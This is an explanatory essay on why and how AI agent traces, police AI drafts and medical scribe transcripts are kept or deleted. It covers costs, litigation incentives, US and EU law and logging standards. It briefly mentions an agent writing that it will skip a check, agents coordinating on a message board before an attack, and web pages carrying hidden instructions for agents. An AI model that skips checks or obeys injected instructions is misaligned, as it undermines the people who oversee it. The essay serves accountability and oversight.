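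Careless logging can multiply the storage a trace needs. Each time an agent calls the model, its software usually sends the earlier text again. If an agent makes 1,000 calls that average 100,000 tokens each, a log that saves every call in full holds 100 million tokens, or 400 megabytes, most of it repeated. The software can instead save each piece of text once and record which pieces went into which call. An agent that browses the web and saves 2,000 screenshots of half a megabyte each adds a gigabyte, 25 times as much as the text. Storing that gigabyte for six months would still cost only about 12 cents.

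Reading traces costs far more than storing them. METR's team used about $400,000 of API credits to investigate about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 each. This is an upper estimate, because the total covers all the experiments in the investigation. Analysing a trace this closely could still cost tens of thousands of times as much as storing it for six months. A company with a thousand runs a day would spend $300,000 a day to read them all at that price.

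The cost of reading traces is a poor reason to delete them, because a company can keep every trace and read only those connected with a known failure. But a company that never searches its old runs will miss failures like the Medicare breach and the Philadelphia tip. It can search them for less by using a cheap first check to select traces for close reading. If the check costs $1 a trace and selects one in a thousand, a company with a thousand runs a day would spend $1,300 a day instead of $300,000.

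Retrieval and preparation cost money too. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI keeps chats in searchable form for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for longer storage. An OpenAI engineer estimated that removing identifying details from the 20 million chats would take three to four weeks at a fifth of one person's time, or three to four working days, plus computing costs. That is a modest amount of labour, though the plaintiffs dispute other estimates by the same engineer.

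People who need a record often could not have made it themselves. TinyFish points out that airlines have to pay for their flight recorders and that American hospitals cannot charge patients for finding their files. By the same principle, the wholesaler and its vendor would have to pay for the agent's trace, because only they could have recorded the run as it happened.

### Records that can be used against their keeper

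Another, less public reason for companies to delete traces is that somebody might use them in court. TinyFish argues that AI providers limit how long they keep data from outside evaluations to reduce their legal exposure, and that companies that host agents see detailed logs as both a legal risk and an expense. Each company's policy may be defensible, but together these policies can leave nobody with enough data to reconstruct an incident.

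A company can have a large financial incentive to delete traces. For example, ten people might sue a company for £100,000 each. If full traces would prove the company at fault in six cases, but only three claimants could prove fault without them, deleting the traces would save it £300,000, far more than the cost of storing them. The saving shrinks if, without traces to clear it, the company would lose cases it deserved to win. But a company that expects to be at fault more often than claimants can prove without traces has a financial reason to keep less trace data.

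Wang's order may have strengthened that incentive. Willison thought the order put OpenAI at a serious competitive disadvantage, because paying API customers might switch to providers that could still promise to delete their data. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* reported that organisations were rushing to adopt zero-retention agreements. An order to preserve data in one lawsuit may therefore have left less data for investigators in later cases.

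Unlike the objections based on privacy and security, this objection offers the public no benefit in return for the lost evidence. It is still a good prediction of how companies will behave, so a scheme that relies on them to keep incriminating records voluntarily has to address it.

### Cockpit recordings and confidential reports

US law limits who can hear a cockpit voice recording. The NTSB may release only a transcript of the parts relevant to the accident, not the audio. Someone suing an airline can obtain the recording only if a judge reviews it in private and decides that the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial. The judge must then restrict who else hears it. The FAA may not use the recording to fine pilots or suspend their licences.

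These limits do not cover flight data recorder readings, and a similar division could work for agents. A victim could obtain a trace's list of actions on ordinary terms, while a judge would review the conversations and the model's reasoning before releasing any of them. In the invoice case, the judge would probably have to release some of the reasoning, because the actions alone are consistent with three different causes.

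The rules suit people better than companies. Pilots have to work near a microphone that picks up small talk of no public concern. The wholesaler's clerks and customers have a similar privacy interest in what an agent's trace reveals about them. The vendor mostly wants to avoid liability and protect trade secrets. A judge can protect the secrets by restricting who sees the trace, while still letting the supplier that lost £18,400 see it.

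NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System addresses the fear of punishment more directly. A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes a mistake can report it to NASA, which removes the person's identity before adding the report to a database. If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

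TinyFish says the system has received more than a million reports because of this waiver, because identities are removed, and because NASA holds the data instead of the FAA. TinyFish also notes that SAFE, a proposal for reporting AI agent incidents, offers neither immunity nor an independent body to hold the evidence.

NASA's model of confidential reporting would suit employees of AI companies much better than the companies themselves. Staff at OpenAI saw agents using a message board in late May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and a confidential channel could have let them warn outsiders early. But few companies run a thousand agents on an unreleased model, so removing a company's name from a report would hardly disguise the source. The company is also usually the party that can afford to compensate the victim.

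The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will generally waive a fine if an airline promptly reports its own accidental violation, before the agency finds out, and fixes the cause. Injured passengers can still sue. An AI regulator could adopt the same policy, which would remove one reason for companies to delete traces but leave the threat of lawsuits. Removing that threat too would mean asking victims to give up compensation so that companies would be more honest.

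### What each compromise loses

A company can keep most traces briefly and keep a run's trace longer if the run sets off an alarm. The benefit depends on how well the alarm detects failures. The table assumes that the alarm catches 40% of failures immediately and goes off on 1% of runs, whose traces the company keeps for 180 days. It also assumes that people discover the other failures after 60 days on average, following the pattern used earlier to calculate retention windows.

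| Policy | Amount in storage, in days' worth of traces | Failures per 1,000 whose trace survives until discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days, no alarm | 30 | About 390 |
| 30 days, extended to 180 after an alarm | 31.5 | About 640 |
| 180 days, no alarm | 180 | About 950 |

On these assumptions, the alarm preserves 250 more traces, which is well worth the 5% increase in storage. The policy still loses the traces of about 360 in every 1,000 failures. The alarm missed all of these failures, and investigators would have the most to learn from them.

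Alarms also fail for ordinary reasons. In March 2026, thieves stole one of METR's API keys and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its normal work uses huge numbers of tokens and produces many meaningless error messages. If METR had kept its traces for only a week, it would have lost those from the first two weeks of the theft by the time it ended.

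Anthropic and OpenAI have taken different approaches to retention. Anthropic requires business customers to accept 30 days' retention to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI was testing a system that preserves zero retention but looks for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends the company a narrow safety signal. This could help OpenAI stop an attacker. But if the customer had kept nothing either, an investigator would know that the system had sent a signal but couldn't see why.

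Redaction preserves the outline of a run but can remove the detail that matters. If a vendor's software blacks out every bank account number, an investigator cannot see that the number on a forged invoice differed from the one on file. Replacing each number with a consistent code works better. If the software always replaces the old account with "account A" and the forger's with "account B", the investigator can see the switch without knowing either number, and somebody else can hold the list that links codes to accounts. The GDPR still treats coded data as personal while such a list exists. Codes also do little to protect privacy in free text, where a person's circumstances can identify them.

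A company can also delete the trace and keep only its fingerprint, which makes sense when somebody else has the trace. If the wholesaler keeps a copy and the provider keeps the fingerprint, the provider holds no readable text but can help prove that the wholesaler has not edited its copy. If both keep only fingerprints, nobody can find out what the agent did.

Depositing the trace with a third party loses the least evidence, because the whole text survives and the vendor under suspicion no longer has the only copy. The vendor could encrypt each trace before sending it so that the third party cannot read it. But if only the vendor has the key, it can still refuse to decrypt the trace.

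Splitting the key solves this problem. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 lets any two of three people recover a key, while one alone learns nothing about it. In a toy example, the key is 42. The software picks a random slope, such as 17, and draws a straight line that starts at 42 and rises by 17 at each step. The vendor gets the line's height after one step (59), the wholesaler gets its height after two (76), and an insurer gets its height after three (93). Anyone with two of these numbers can work out the slope and follow the line back to 42, but someone with only one number can't tell where the line starts. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that prevents a single number from narrowing the possibilities.

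With the key split this way, the wholesaler and the insurer could open the trace even if the vendor refused. The vendor would have to delete its copy of the whole key after the split, or it could still read every trace alone. Depositing the traces would not shield the vendor from lawsuits, since a court can order a company to retrieve records it has the right to retrieve. It would also make the custodian an attractive target for thieves, though they would need two shares of the key as well as the files.

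These measures can be combined. The vendor's software could replace passwords and account numbers with codes, encrypt each trace, send it to the custodian every few minutes and have the custodian delete it after 180 days. The wholesaler would have had the evidence it needed when the packaging company called after three weeks. It would still have lacked that evidence if the call had come on day 181, or if the vendor had not built the software to record the check on the bank details.

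## When keeping no record is a fault

The American company Axon makes Tasers, police body cameras and Draft One, a product that uses a language model to turn the sound from an officer's camera into a draft police report, with bracketed gaps for facts that nobody said aloud. The officer edits the text, types their name under a statement that the report is accurate, and submits it. Axon originally designed Draft One not to save the model's draft. Companies seldom explain such choices, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, quotes an Axon product manager telling a panel discussion that this one was "by design". The manager said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police departments and prosecutors.

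American prosecutors must give the defence any evidence that could help the accused, and an AI draft that contradicts the signed police report could qualify. Suppose a suspect says "yeah" to show that he is listening, and the report records this as an admission of theft. At trial the officer testifies that the suspect admitted nothing, and blames the AI for the sentence. The camera's recording normally survives, so the court can hear the "yeah". Without the draft, though, the court cannot tell whether the cause was a software error or a false statement by the officer.

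### What EFF found

In 2025 EFF examined records from dozens of police agencies that used Draft One, along with Axon's manuals. It found that Axon's audit logs recorded when an officer asked for a draft and signed the statement, but not the draft or the officer's changes. If an officer generated several drafts from one recording, nobody could check later whether they differed.

Many departments could not list the reports that AI had helped to write. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that such reports were "not searchable". The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 written over about four months, but only because its officers had to mention Draft One in the text. When police in Frederick, Colorado, asked Axon for help with a similar search, a representative first said there was no filter for it. Axon then exported the data itself, which it could do because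 it tracked internally which reports used the product.

Another Axon director defended the missing drafts by comparing Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. EFF replied that a Draft One report has two authors, whereas a report typed in a word processor has one. EFF's argument is stronger because the model's draft, unlike earlier drafts that show an officer changing their mind, is the output of a commercial product, and outsiders need it to measure how often the product is wrong.

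A defence lawyer can see from the label on a Draft One report that AI helped to write it, but not which sentences came from the AI. Axon did not address this gap when it said, in a response published by the Business and Human Rights Centre, that its safeguards make the use of Draft One "visible at every stage".

Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes a programme that uses a language model to compare drafts with the reports officers submitted, to learn where Draft One needs improvement. Axon could keep summaries of the edits, with personal details removed, for up to seven years. These summaries would not help a particular defendant, but the programme shows that comparing the two versions was practical and that Axon thought the results worth keeping.

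### What changed in California

California's governor signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 524 (AI Use by Law Enforcement)* requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report. For the same period, they must keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage the AI drew on. The report has to name the AI program, and the officer has to sign that the facts are true. Utah also passed a law in 2025 that requires a disclaimer and the officer's certification, but, by EFF's account, California went further by requiring agencies to keep the draft.

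The public defenders' association sponsored the bill, and police groups opposed it. According to KQED's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI*, the Peace Officers Research Association of California complained that the original version would have made agencies keep every interim draft, and welcomed the narrower text. Fresno police said they were working with their vendor on a way to store first drafts. EFF pointed out that either Axon would have to change its product or officers would have to save the drafts themselves.

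Axon did change it, and its *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes a setting that retains each original draft and a report that lets administrators download them. The guide still says that Axon "will" release the feature in December 2025, so it is poor evidence of when departments received it. The setting is available only in the US and is off by default, which Axon says avoids storing drafts before a department has updated its policies. One version of Axon's product page still advertises logging "without storing the draft itself". Outside California, then, a department that doesn't turn the setting on will keep no drafts.

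Departments that turn on draft saving can still lose drafts. One option deletes a draft when the department deletes the footage behind it, which would violate the California law if the report must be kept longer than the footage. The guide tells departments in that position not to use the option. In Axon's records system, redacting a report while partially sealing it deletes the entire original draft unless someone downloads the draft first.

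Before Draft One writes a report, an officer can dictate or type extra details for it to include. The audit trail records that the officer did so, but Axon does not store the words. The table shows what an investigator could learn about a false sentence in a signed report.

| Where the false sentence came from | No draft kept | Original draft kept |
|---|---|---|
| The model misheard or invented it | Cannot tell | It is in the draft but not in the recording |
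| The officer supplied it before the draft | Cannot tell | It is in the draft but not in the recording |
| The officer added it while editing | Cannot tell | It is missing from the draft |

The retained draft shows which sentences the officer added later. If the officer also supplied notes beforehand, the draft cannot show whether the model or the officer invented a detail. California's law defines a first draft as one "produced solely by artificial intelligence" and does not mention the notes that went into it.

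### Medical conversations deleted after two weeks

Doctors use similar software, called AI scribes, to record and transcribe consultations and draft the medical notes. About 30% of US doctors use one, according to *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026), a *New York Times* article reprinted in the *Oman Observer*. Retention varies by hospital and vendor. UCLA Health keeps the audio and transcript for 14 days, and Microsoft says its Dragon Copilot stores them for up to 90 days. The note stays in the patient's record, but patients usually cannot see the transcript.

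*SB 524* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the California bill, gives an example of the errors that can result. A patient with HIV mentioned pine needles in their yard, and the software described the patient as an intravenous drug user. A later reader of that note would have no reason to doubt it, but the transcript would quickly show the error if someone had kept it.

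Goodman and Morgan argued for keeping transcripts in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in December 2025, according to IPCSG's *AI Medical Scribes*, a summary on a blog for prostate cancer patients. They say few studies have tested how often AI scribes invent or omit things in real consultations, or whether doctors notice, and researchers need transcripts to measure this. In a hypothetical example, a patient describes back pain "like fire across the side" that hurts to touch but does not worsen with movement. The scribe's note says "musculoskeletal back pain" and recommends physiotherapy. The patient's own words point towards shingles without a rash, but a later doctor who had only the note would have no reason to consider it.

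Goodman and Morgan report that most US hospitals delete transcripts once the doctor has finished the note, mainly because they fear malpractice suits. Doctors can therefore check the note against the transcript, but the transcript is gone before a lawyer would normally ask for it. Hospitals do not publish these policies, so Goodman and Morgan relied on conversations with colleagues and professional networks. Some scribe companies keep anonymised transcripts to develop new products.

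Suppose patients discover a missed diagnosis after six months on average, and the delays are distributed as in the earlier calculations. A 14-day retention window would preserve the transcript in about 7% of cases, and a 90-day window in about 39%.

The privacy reasons for deletion are stronger here than for Draft One. Patients tell doctors things they tell nobody else, and some will say less if they know a recording will be kept. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* adds that scribes also capture details about relatives and friends who never agreed to a recording. The same study notes that doctors used to leave casual remarks out of the record, but a transcript includes them.

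James Flynn of Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that advises hospitals, offers a different reason. He warns that keeping too much creates its own risk in litigation, and that "excess AI artifacts muddy that narrative". His colleague Alaap Shah would keep the AI's logs in a separate repository, outside the medical record, which would address the clutter without deleting the evidence. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* identifies the harder problem for hospitals, which is that a transcript might contradict the finished note. But an injured patient would need to find that contradiction, and a transcript can also help a doctor who gave the right warning and failed to write it down.

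Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026), in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, propose a compromise in which hospitals keep the audio only until the doctor has checked the transcript, or for a short period of quality checks, and then destroy it. Hospitals would replace patients' names with codes in the transcript and let an independent body use it to audit care, separately from any disciplinary process. Misrai and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check a transcript's accuracy once the audio is gone. They also accept that recording may make doctors speak defensively, and that patients must be free to refuse.

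### When American courts punish lost evidence

A hospital that deletes a transcript after 14 days has probably not committed spoliation. In US civil cases, the duty to preserve evidence begins when somebody sues or when a lawsuit over particular events becomes reasonably foreseeable. The general expectation that some patient will eventually sue is not enough. If a patient complains of a serious error on day ten, the hospital should stop the deletion due on day 14. But when the patient first learns of the error in month six, the transcript is deleted long before the duty begins.

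Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), which took its present form in 2015, governs lost electronic information in the federal courts. A judge applying it asks four questions in order:

1. Should the party have preserved the information because it expected or was already involved in a lawsuit?
2. Did the party lose it by failing to take reasonable steps?
3. Is it impossible to restore the information or obtain it elsewhere?
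4. Did the loss harm the other side, or did the party intend to deprive the other side of the evidence?

If the answer to any of the first three is no, the rule provides no remedy. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order steps to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the missing data. The judge must find intent before presuming that the information was unfavourable, telling the jury that it may or must presume so, or deciding the case against the party that lost it. Carelessness, however serious, is not enough for these harshest measures.

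The rule usually doesn't apply to a product that never writes a record, because it covers information that a party once had and lost. The general duty to preserve evidence doesn't require anyone to create it either. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a file existed and the court could ask about it. By contrast, a vendor that decided in 2024 not to log an agent's checks has nothing to preserve when a customer sues in 2026.

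According to the official notes to Rule 37(e), breaking another law's retention requirement does not by itself prove a failure to preserve evidence for a particular lawsuit. A police department that ignored SB 524 would have broken California law, but a federal judge would still have to decide when the department should have expected the lawsuit.

In two cases, courts required companies to keep records once a lawsuit had begun, but neither ruling made the original design unlawful. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios sued TorrentSpy, a search site for shared files. Its servers held details of visitors' requests briefly in memory but never saved them, and the court ordered the site to start saving them. It did not punish the site for the data already lost, because the operators had believed in good faith that they did not have to keep it. In the second case, the game maker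 Epic sued Google, which then left employees to decide whether to turn off a system that deleted many of their chats after 24 hours. A federal judge found in 2023 that Google had failed to preserve the chats, and later told the jury it could assume that the lost ones would have hurt Google.

Rule 37(e) does not apply to criminal trials, where most Draft One reports matter, and defendants there face a harder test. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police had failed to refrigerate clothing that might have identified an attacker. The Supreme Court held that losing potentially useful evidence does not violate the right to a fair trial unless the police acted in bad faith. In 2000, a newer DNA test cleared Larry Youngblood, the man convicted of the attack.

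The remark about disclosure headaches came from someone who worked for Axon, but the duty rests on the police, who may have bought the product just to save time. The remark therefore doesn't prove that the police acted in bad faith. When a vendor chooses what to record and its customer answers in court, the motive and the duty can belong to different organisations.

### Europe's presumptions of defect

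European law comes closer to penalising a missing record. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The manufacturer must then hand over relevant evidence "at its disposal", to the extent that this is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court will presume that a product was defective in any of these situations:

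- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence it was required to produce.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

A broader presumption applies when proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, particularly because the product is technically complex. If the claimant also shows that the product was probably defective, or that the defect probably caused the damage, the court must presume the point that the claimant cannot prove. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

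A manufacturer that never kept a log probably does not trigger the directive's first presumption by failing to produce one, because the log was never at its disposal. A court can require the manufacturer to compile a new document from data it has, but not from data it never collected. The second presumption might apply if a safety law required the log, as the EU's AI Act does for some systems.

The broader presumption is more useful to a patient, who could argue that the missing log helps make proof excessively difficult. The directive emphasises technical complexity but doesn't limit the difficulty to it, so the argument has a reasonable chance, though no court has yet ruled on it. The patient would still need enough other evidence to show that a defect was likely.

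The directive would not help the wholesaler recover its £18,400 even if the wholesaler were in the EU, because only individuals can claim and purely financial losses do not count. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to preserve and disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presume a breach of duty if they refused. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The proposal also covered only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so it would have had the same gap.

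### Four companies and one missing log

The law mostly concerns what a company did with its records after a dispute began. There is also a moral argument that a designer is at fault for leaving out a log in the first place if the harm was foreseeable, the log would have cost little, and the designer benefits from its absence while other people are harmed by it.

Suppose four companies each sell hospitals an agent that reads doctors' referral letters and marks patients urgent or routine. None of the agents saves the text it extracted from the letter or its reasons for the decision. A doctor writes that a patient has been coughing up blood, the agent marks the case routine, and the patient waits four months for a cancer diagnosis. The letter survives, but nobody can tell whether the agent misread it or read it correctly and ignored the symptom. The first company left out the log to protect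 patients' privacy, the second to save money, the third because nobody thought to include one, and the fourth to avoid lawsuits.

| Company's reason | Was the harm foreseeable? | Was the log cheap? | Did the company benefit? | Who bore the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Yes | To store, but it put patients' data at risk | Yes, as a side effect | Injured patients, though all patients gained some privacy |
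| Money | Yes | Yes, unless the files were very large | Yes, slightly | Injured patients |
| Oversight | Yes, if anybody had asked | Yes | Yes, by luck | Injured patients |
| Lawsuits | Yes, and this was the reason | Yes | Yes, as intended | Injured patients |

All four could have foreseen the harm. A company that sells software to sort urgent patients from routine ones must expect some mistakes and expect hospitals to investigate them. The third company did not think about this, but the test in negligence law is what a reasonable designer would have foreseen. It would have a better excuse if it had been the first to build such an agent and had failed to record an obscure detail rather than the reason for a decision.

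The companies differ more clearly in the burden of keeping a record. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is required if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. For the referral agent, the burden includes the risk to privacy as well as the price of storage.

Suppose the agent handles 100,000 patients' letters a year, and the logs would expose a recurring fault in time to spare five patients a year an average loss of £100,000 each. The logs are then worth £500,000 a year and cost a few hundred pounds to store. If there is a 1% chance each year that thieves steal the logs, and a theft would harm each of the 100,000 patients by £50 on average, the expected harm is £50,000 a year, so the company should keep the logs. If the chance is 10% and the average harm is £100,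 the expected harm is £1 million a year, and not keeping them is reasonable.

These figures are invented, but they show what the first company would have to establish. It would also have to explain why it could not reduce the risk by replacing names with codes or deleting the logs after six months. If it never considered either option, its decision was careless, even though its concern for privacy was sincere. The second company's decision is easier to calculate and harder to defend because text costs so little to store.

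The third premise, that the company benefits, matters much less than it seems to. All four companies benefit, so the premise cannot distinguish among them. Having no log can also hurt a company, for example if the hospital's scanner was to blame and the log would have proved it, yet the patient would be no better off. Benefit is a reason to suspect a company's motives and check its explanation, but the case for fault does not depend on it.

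The fourth premise, about who bears the cost, is incomplete. A passer-by with a phone in their pocket commits no wrong by failing to film a car crash, even though filming would have been free and the victim needed the evidence. A company that sells an agent is different because it created the risk and nobody else could have recorded the agent's reasons. These two facts make its failure to keep a record a plausible breach of duty, not just unhelpful. They also limit the duty to what the company's own product did, so the company would not have to record everything that happens in the hospital.

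### Motive or effect

The patient loses the same evidence in all four cases, which is a good reason to judge the companies by the effect of their choices. A test of motive would also be easy to evade, because the fourth company could issue the same press release as the first and an outsider would struggle to tell them apart. Few companies will describe their reasons as frankly as Axon's product manager did, and even fewer are likely to after that example.

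One way to test a privacy explanation is to look at what else the company keeps. A scribe vendor that deletes transcripts to protect patients, but keeps anonymised copies to train its next product, evidently considers anonymising them protection enough for its own purposes. It would need to explain why it could not preserve evidence for a safety review the same way. Goodman and Morgan's proposals, which include protecting some transcripts from use in malpractice suits, at least for a time, suggest another test. If hospitals still deleted the transcripts under that protection, their concern for privacy would be easier to believe, whereas hospitals that began keeping them had probably been deleting them mainly for fear of lawsuits.

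But judging by effect alone would be too harsh on the first company and could harm patients. If every missing record counted as a fault, a company's safest policy would be to keep everything forever, including conversations that patients had good reason to want deleted. A company that weighed the risks carefully and kept less should not face the same penalty as one that set out to defeat its customers' claims.

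It is better to use effect and motive for different decisions. A company should owe the injured patient something if a reasonable designer would have kept the log, given the cost and the risk to privacy. That test would usually cover the second, third and fourth companies, and the first if it ignored safer ways to keep the data. Whether a company also deserves punishment should depend on why it left the log out, and only the fourth company's reason would justify it. Rule 37(e) already divides its remedies in roughly this way, with repair for harm and severe measures for intent, but it applies only once a lawsuit is expected.

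### Making the company prove its case

Shifting the burden of proof seems to make the inquiry into fault unnecessary. If there is no log, the court could presume that the agent made a mistake and let the company prove otherwise, without asking what anybody intended. The main attraction of this presumption is its effect on companies still designing their products.

In a hypothetical example, 100 patients sue over late diagnoses, each for £100,000, and the agent was to blame in 30 cases. Nobody can prove anything without the log, which would always show whether the agent was to blame.

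| Who must prove the case | Company pays without a log | Company pays with a log |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | Nothing | £3 million |
| The company | £10 million | £3 million |

Keeping the log costs the company £3 million if patients carry the burden of proof, but saves it £7 million if the company carries it. Placing the burden on the company therefore gives all four companies a strong reason to keep the log. It might also lead the third company to ask its lawyers what it had overlooked.

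The rule does not make decisions more accurate when the log is missing. If patients bear the burden of proof, 30 people with good claims get nothing, whereas if the company bears it, the company pays £7 million to 70 people its agent did not harm. Making the company pay may be fair if it could easily have kept the log. It is much less fair if the company had a sound reason not to keep one, or if a privacy law required it to delete the data.

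A court therefore still has to decide which records a company should have kept. Florida's Supreme Court faced this question in *Public Health Trust v. Valcin* (1987), where a hospital could not produce the surgeon's notes on a sterilisation operation. The patient had later suffered a dangerous ectopic pregnancy and could not show what had gone wrong. The court held that if missing records prevented a patient from proving her case, the hospital would have to prove that it had not been negligent. The court did not need to debate at length whether the notes should have existed, because Florida already required hospitals to make and keep them.

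## Laws, standards and proposals that require AI systems to keep records

Lawmakers and engineers are still working out which records AI systems should keep. *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), an early proposal by roboticist Alan Winfield and computer scientist Marina Jirotka, argued that robots and other autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. It would continuously record what the robot sensed and the relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why the robot had caused an accident.

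In 2022 Winfield, Jirotka and two colleagues published a voluntary draft open standard for data recorders in social robots, which work among people in places such as care homes. The recorder, which could be a device or software, would save sensor readings, commands to the motors and the control software's decisions. Their research project, RoboTIPS, also staged robot accidents to develop ways of investigating real ones. IEEE 7001, a related voluntary standard from an engineers' association, grades how transparent an autonomous system is to five groups of people, including accident investigators.

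The ethical black box suits a robot whose decisions each fit on one line, such as "obstacle ahead, stop". An agent built on a language model may write thousands of words before it acts, and a recorder that saved only the final decision would miss most of what an investigator needs. Legislators and standards bodies have since had to decide how much of that text a system must record.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

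Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those used for recruitment, credit scoring and policing, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Paying invoices is not listed as a high-risk use, so the requirement probably would not apply to the wholesaler's agent.

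Article 12 of the EU AI Act mostly lists the purposes a log must serve and leaves the vendor to work out which events to record. The log must capture events relevant to spotting risks and substantial changes to the system, to the vendor's monitoring of its product after sale, and to the user organisation's monitoring of how the system runs. The American rule on car crash recorders, by contrast, lists 15 items to save.

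The Article specifies log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as cameras that search a crowd for known faces. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. It need not include inputs that produced no match, so if the system fails to recognise a wanted man, an investigator may be unable to tell whether he ever passed the camera. There is a good reason for this omission, since logging every input would mean storing the face of every passer-by.

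Articles 19 and 26(6) require the vendor and the organisation using the system each to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. The full text of an agent's reasoning may be outside both organisations' control if a separate company supplies the language model and returns only a summary. Article 18 requires the vendor to keep the system's technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator who arrives after a year could find a full description of how the system was built but no record of what it did.

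None of these logging duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. Many practitioners wrongly believe that the duties took effect in August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, a 2026 tutorial on AI evidence. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly.

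Article 73 applies after a serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or serious damage to property. The vendor must normally report the incident within 15 days of learning of it, within ten if somebody has died, and within two for the most disruptive incidents, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. The vendor must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This would stop a vendor from retraining a faulty model without telling them before an inspector could test it. The rule covers changes to the system, but does not expressly require the vendor to stop deleting logs.

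Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the logging duties have been postponed. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are in the same chapter of the Act as the logging duties, so the article's practical effect before the postponed dates is debatable.

### Whether reasoning counts as an event

The Act does not define "event". *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Act's logging articles do not prescribe fields for tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or the delegation of tasks between agents.

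There is a strong case for counting tool results as events, because a result can create a risk that the log is supposed to reveal. The hypothetical agent in the previous section reads doctors' referral letters and marks patients urgent or routine. If that agent looks up a list of warning symptoms and receives an error message, a log that records only the request will make it look as if the lookup worked.

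Whether the Article requires vendors to log a system's reasoning is more debatable. A vendor could compare reasoning to the intermediate sums in a spreadsheet and argue that only the final decision is an event. A regulator could reply that when an agent writes that it will skip a check, it creates a situation that may lead to a risk, which the Article requires vendors to record. The regulator's argument is stronger, but the Article requires only traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and a vendor could reasonably say that a simple sorting tool needs less. Until a court or the European Commission settles the question, a vendor that logs no reasoning could plausibly claim to comply.

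The requirement that systems "technically allow" logging may not require anyone to turn it on. Axon's Draft One lets police departments keep original drafts, but the setting is off by default. A vendor could try the same with an agent's log, although a regulator might answer that a six-month retention duty makes little sense if logging is optional.

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging in AI systems, could settle many of these details. It sets out common capabilities and requirements, along with an information model, a shared way of describing logged events so that different organisations can read one another's records. Companies are meant to use it alongside a risk management process, so their own assessment of the risks will still shape what they log. The standard entered its final ballot on 28 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery. Even after publication, following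 it would not automatically give a company the legal presumption that it complies with the AI Act, because only European standards that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal carry that presumption.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a record format for AI agents that explicitly includes reasoning traces, along with messages, tool calls and system events. Each record has a digital signature so that others can check it. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document for the engineers who write internet standards. Anyone can submit one, and nobody is obliged to use the format. Still, it shows that engineers can treat reasoning as an ordinary part of the record.

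### Working back from causes to records

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from the possible causes of a failure and ask what an investigator would need to test each one. They borrow the approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators follow a chain of causes from an organisation's habits down to one person's mistake. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three kinds:

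- **System factors** are built in before the agent meets a task. They include its training data, the way it learned, its standing instructions and its scaffolding, the ordinary code that connects the model to users and tools.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular job, such as an ambiguous request, a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are the visible mistakes that result, in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

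Sorting a failure this way helps identify who can fix it. For example, a hidden instruction on a web page is a contextual factor, which a user could address by blocking the site. Scaffolding that passes the instruction to the model unfiltered is a system factor, which the vendor has to fix.

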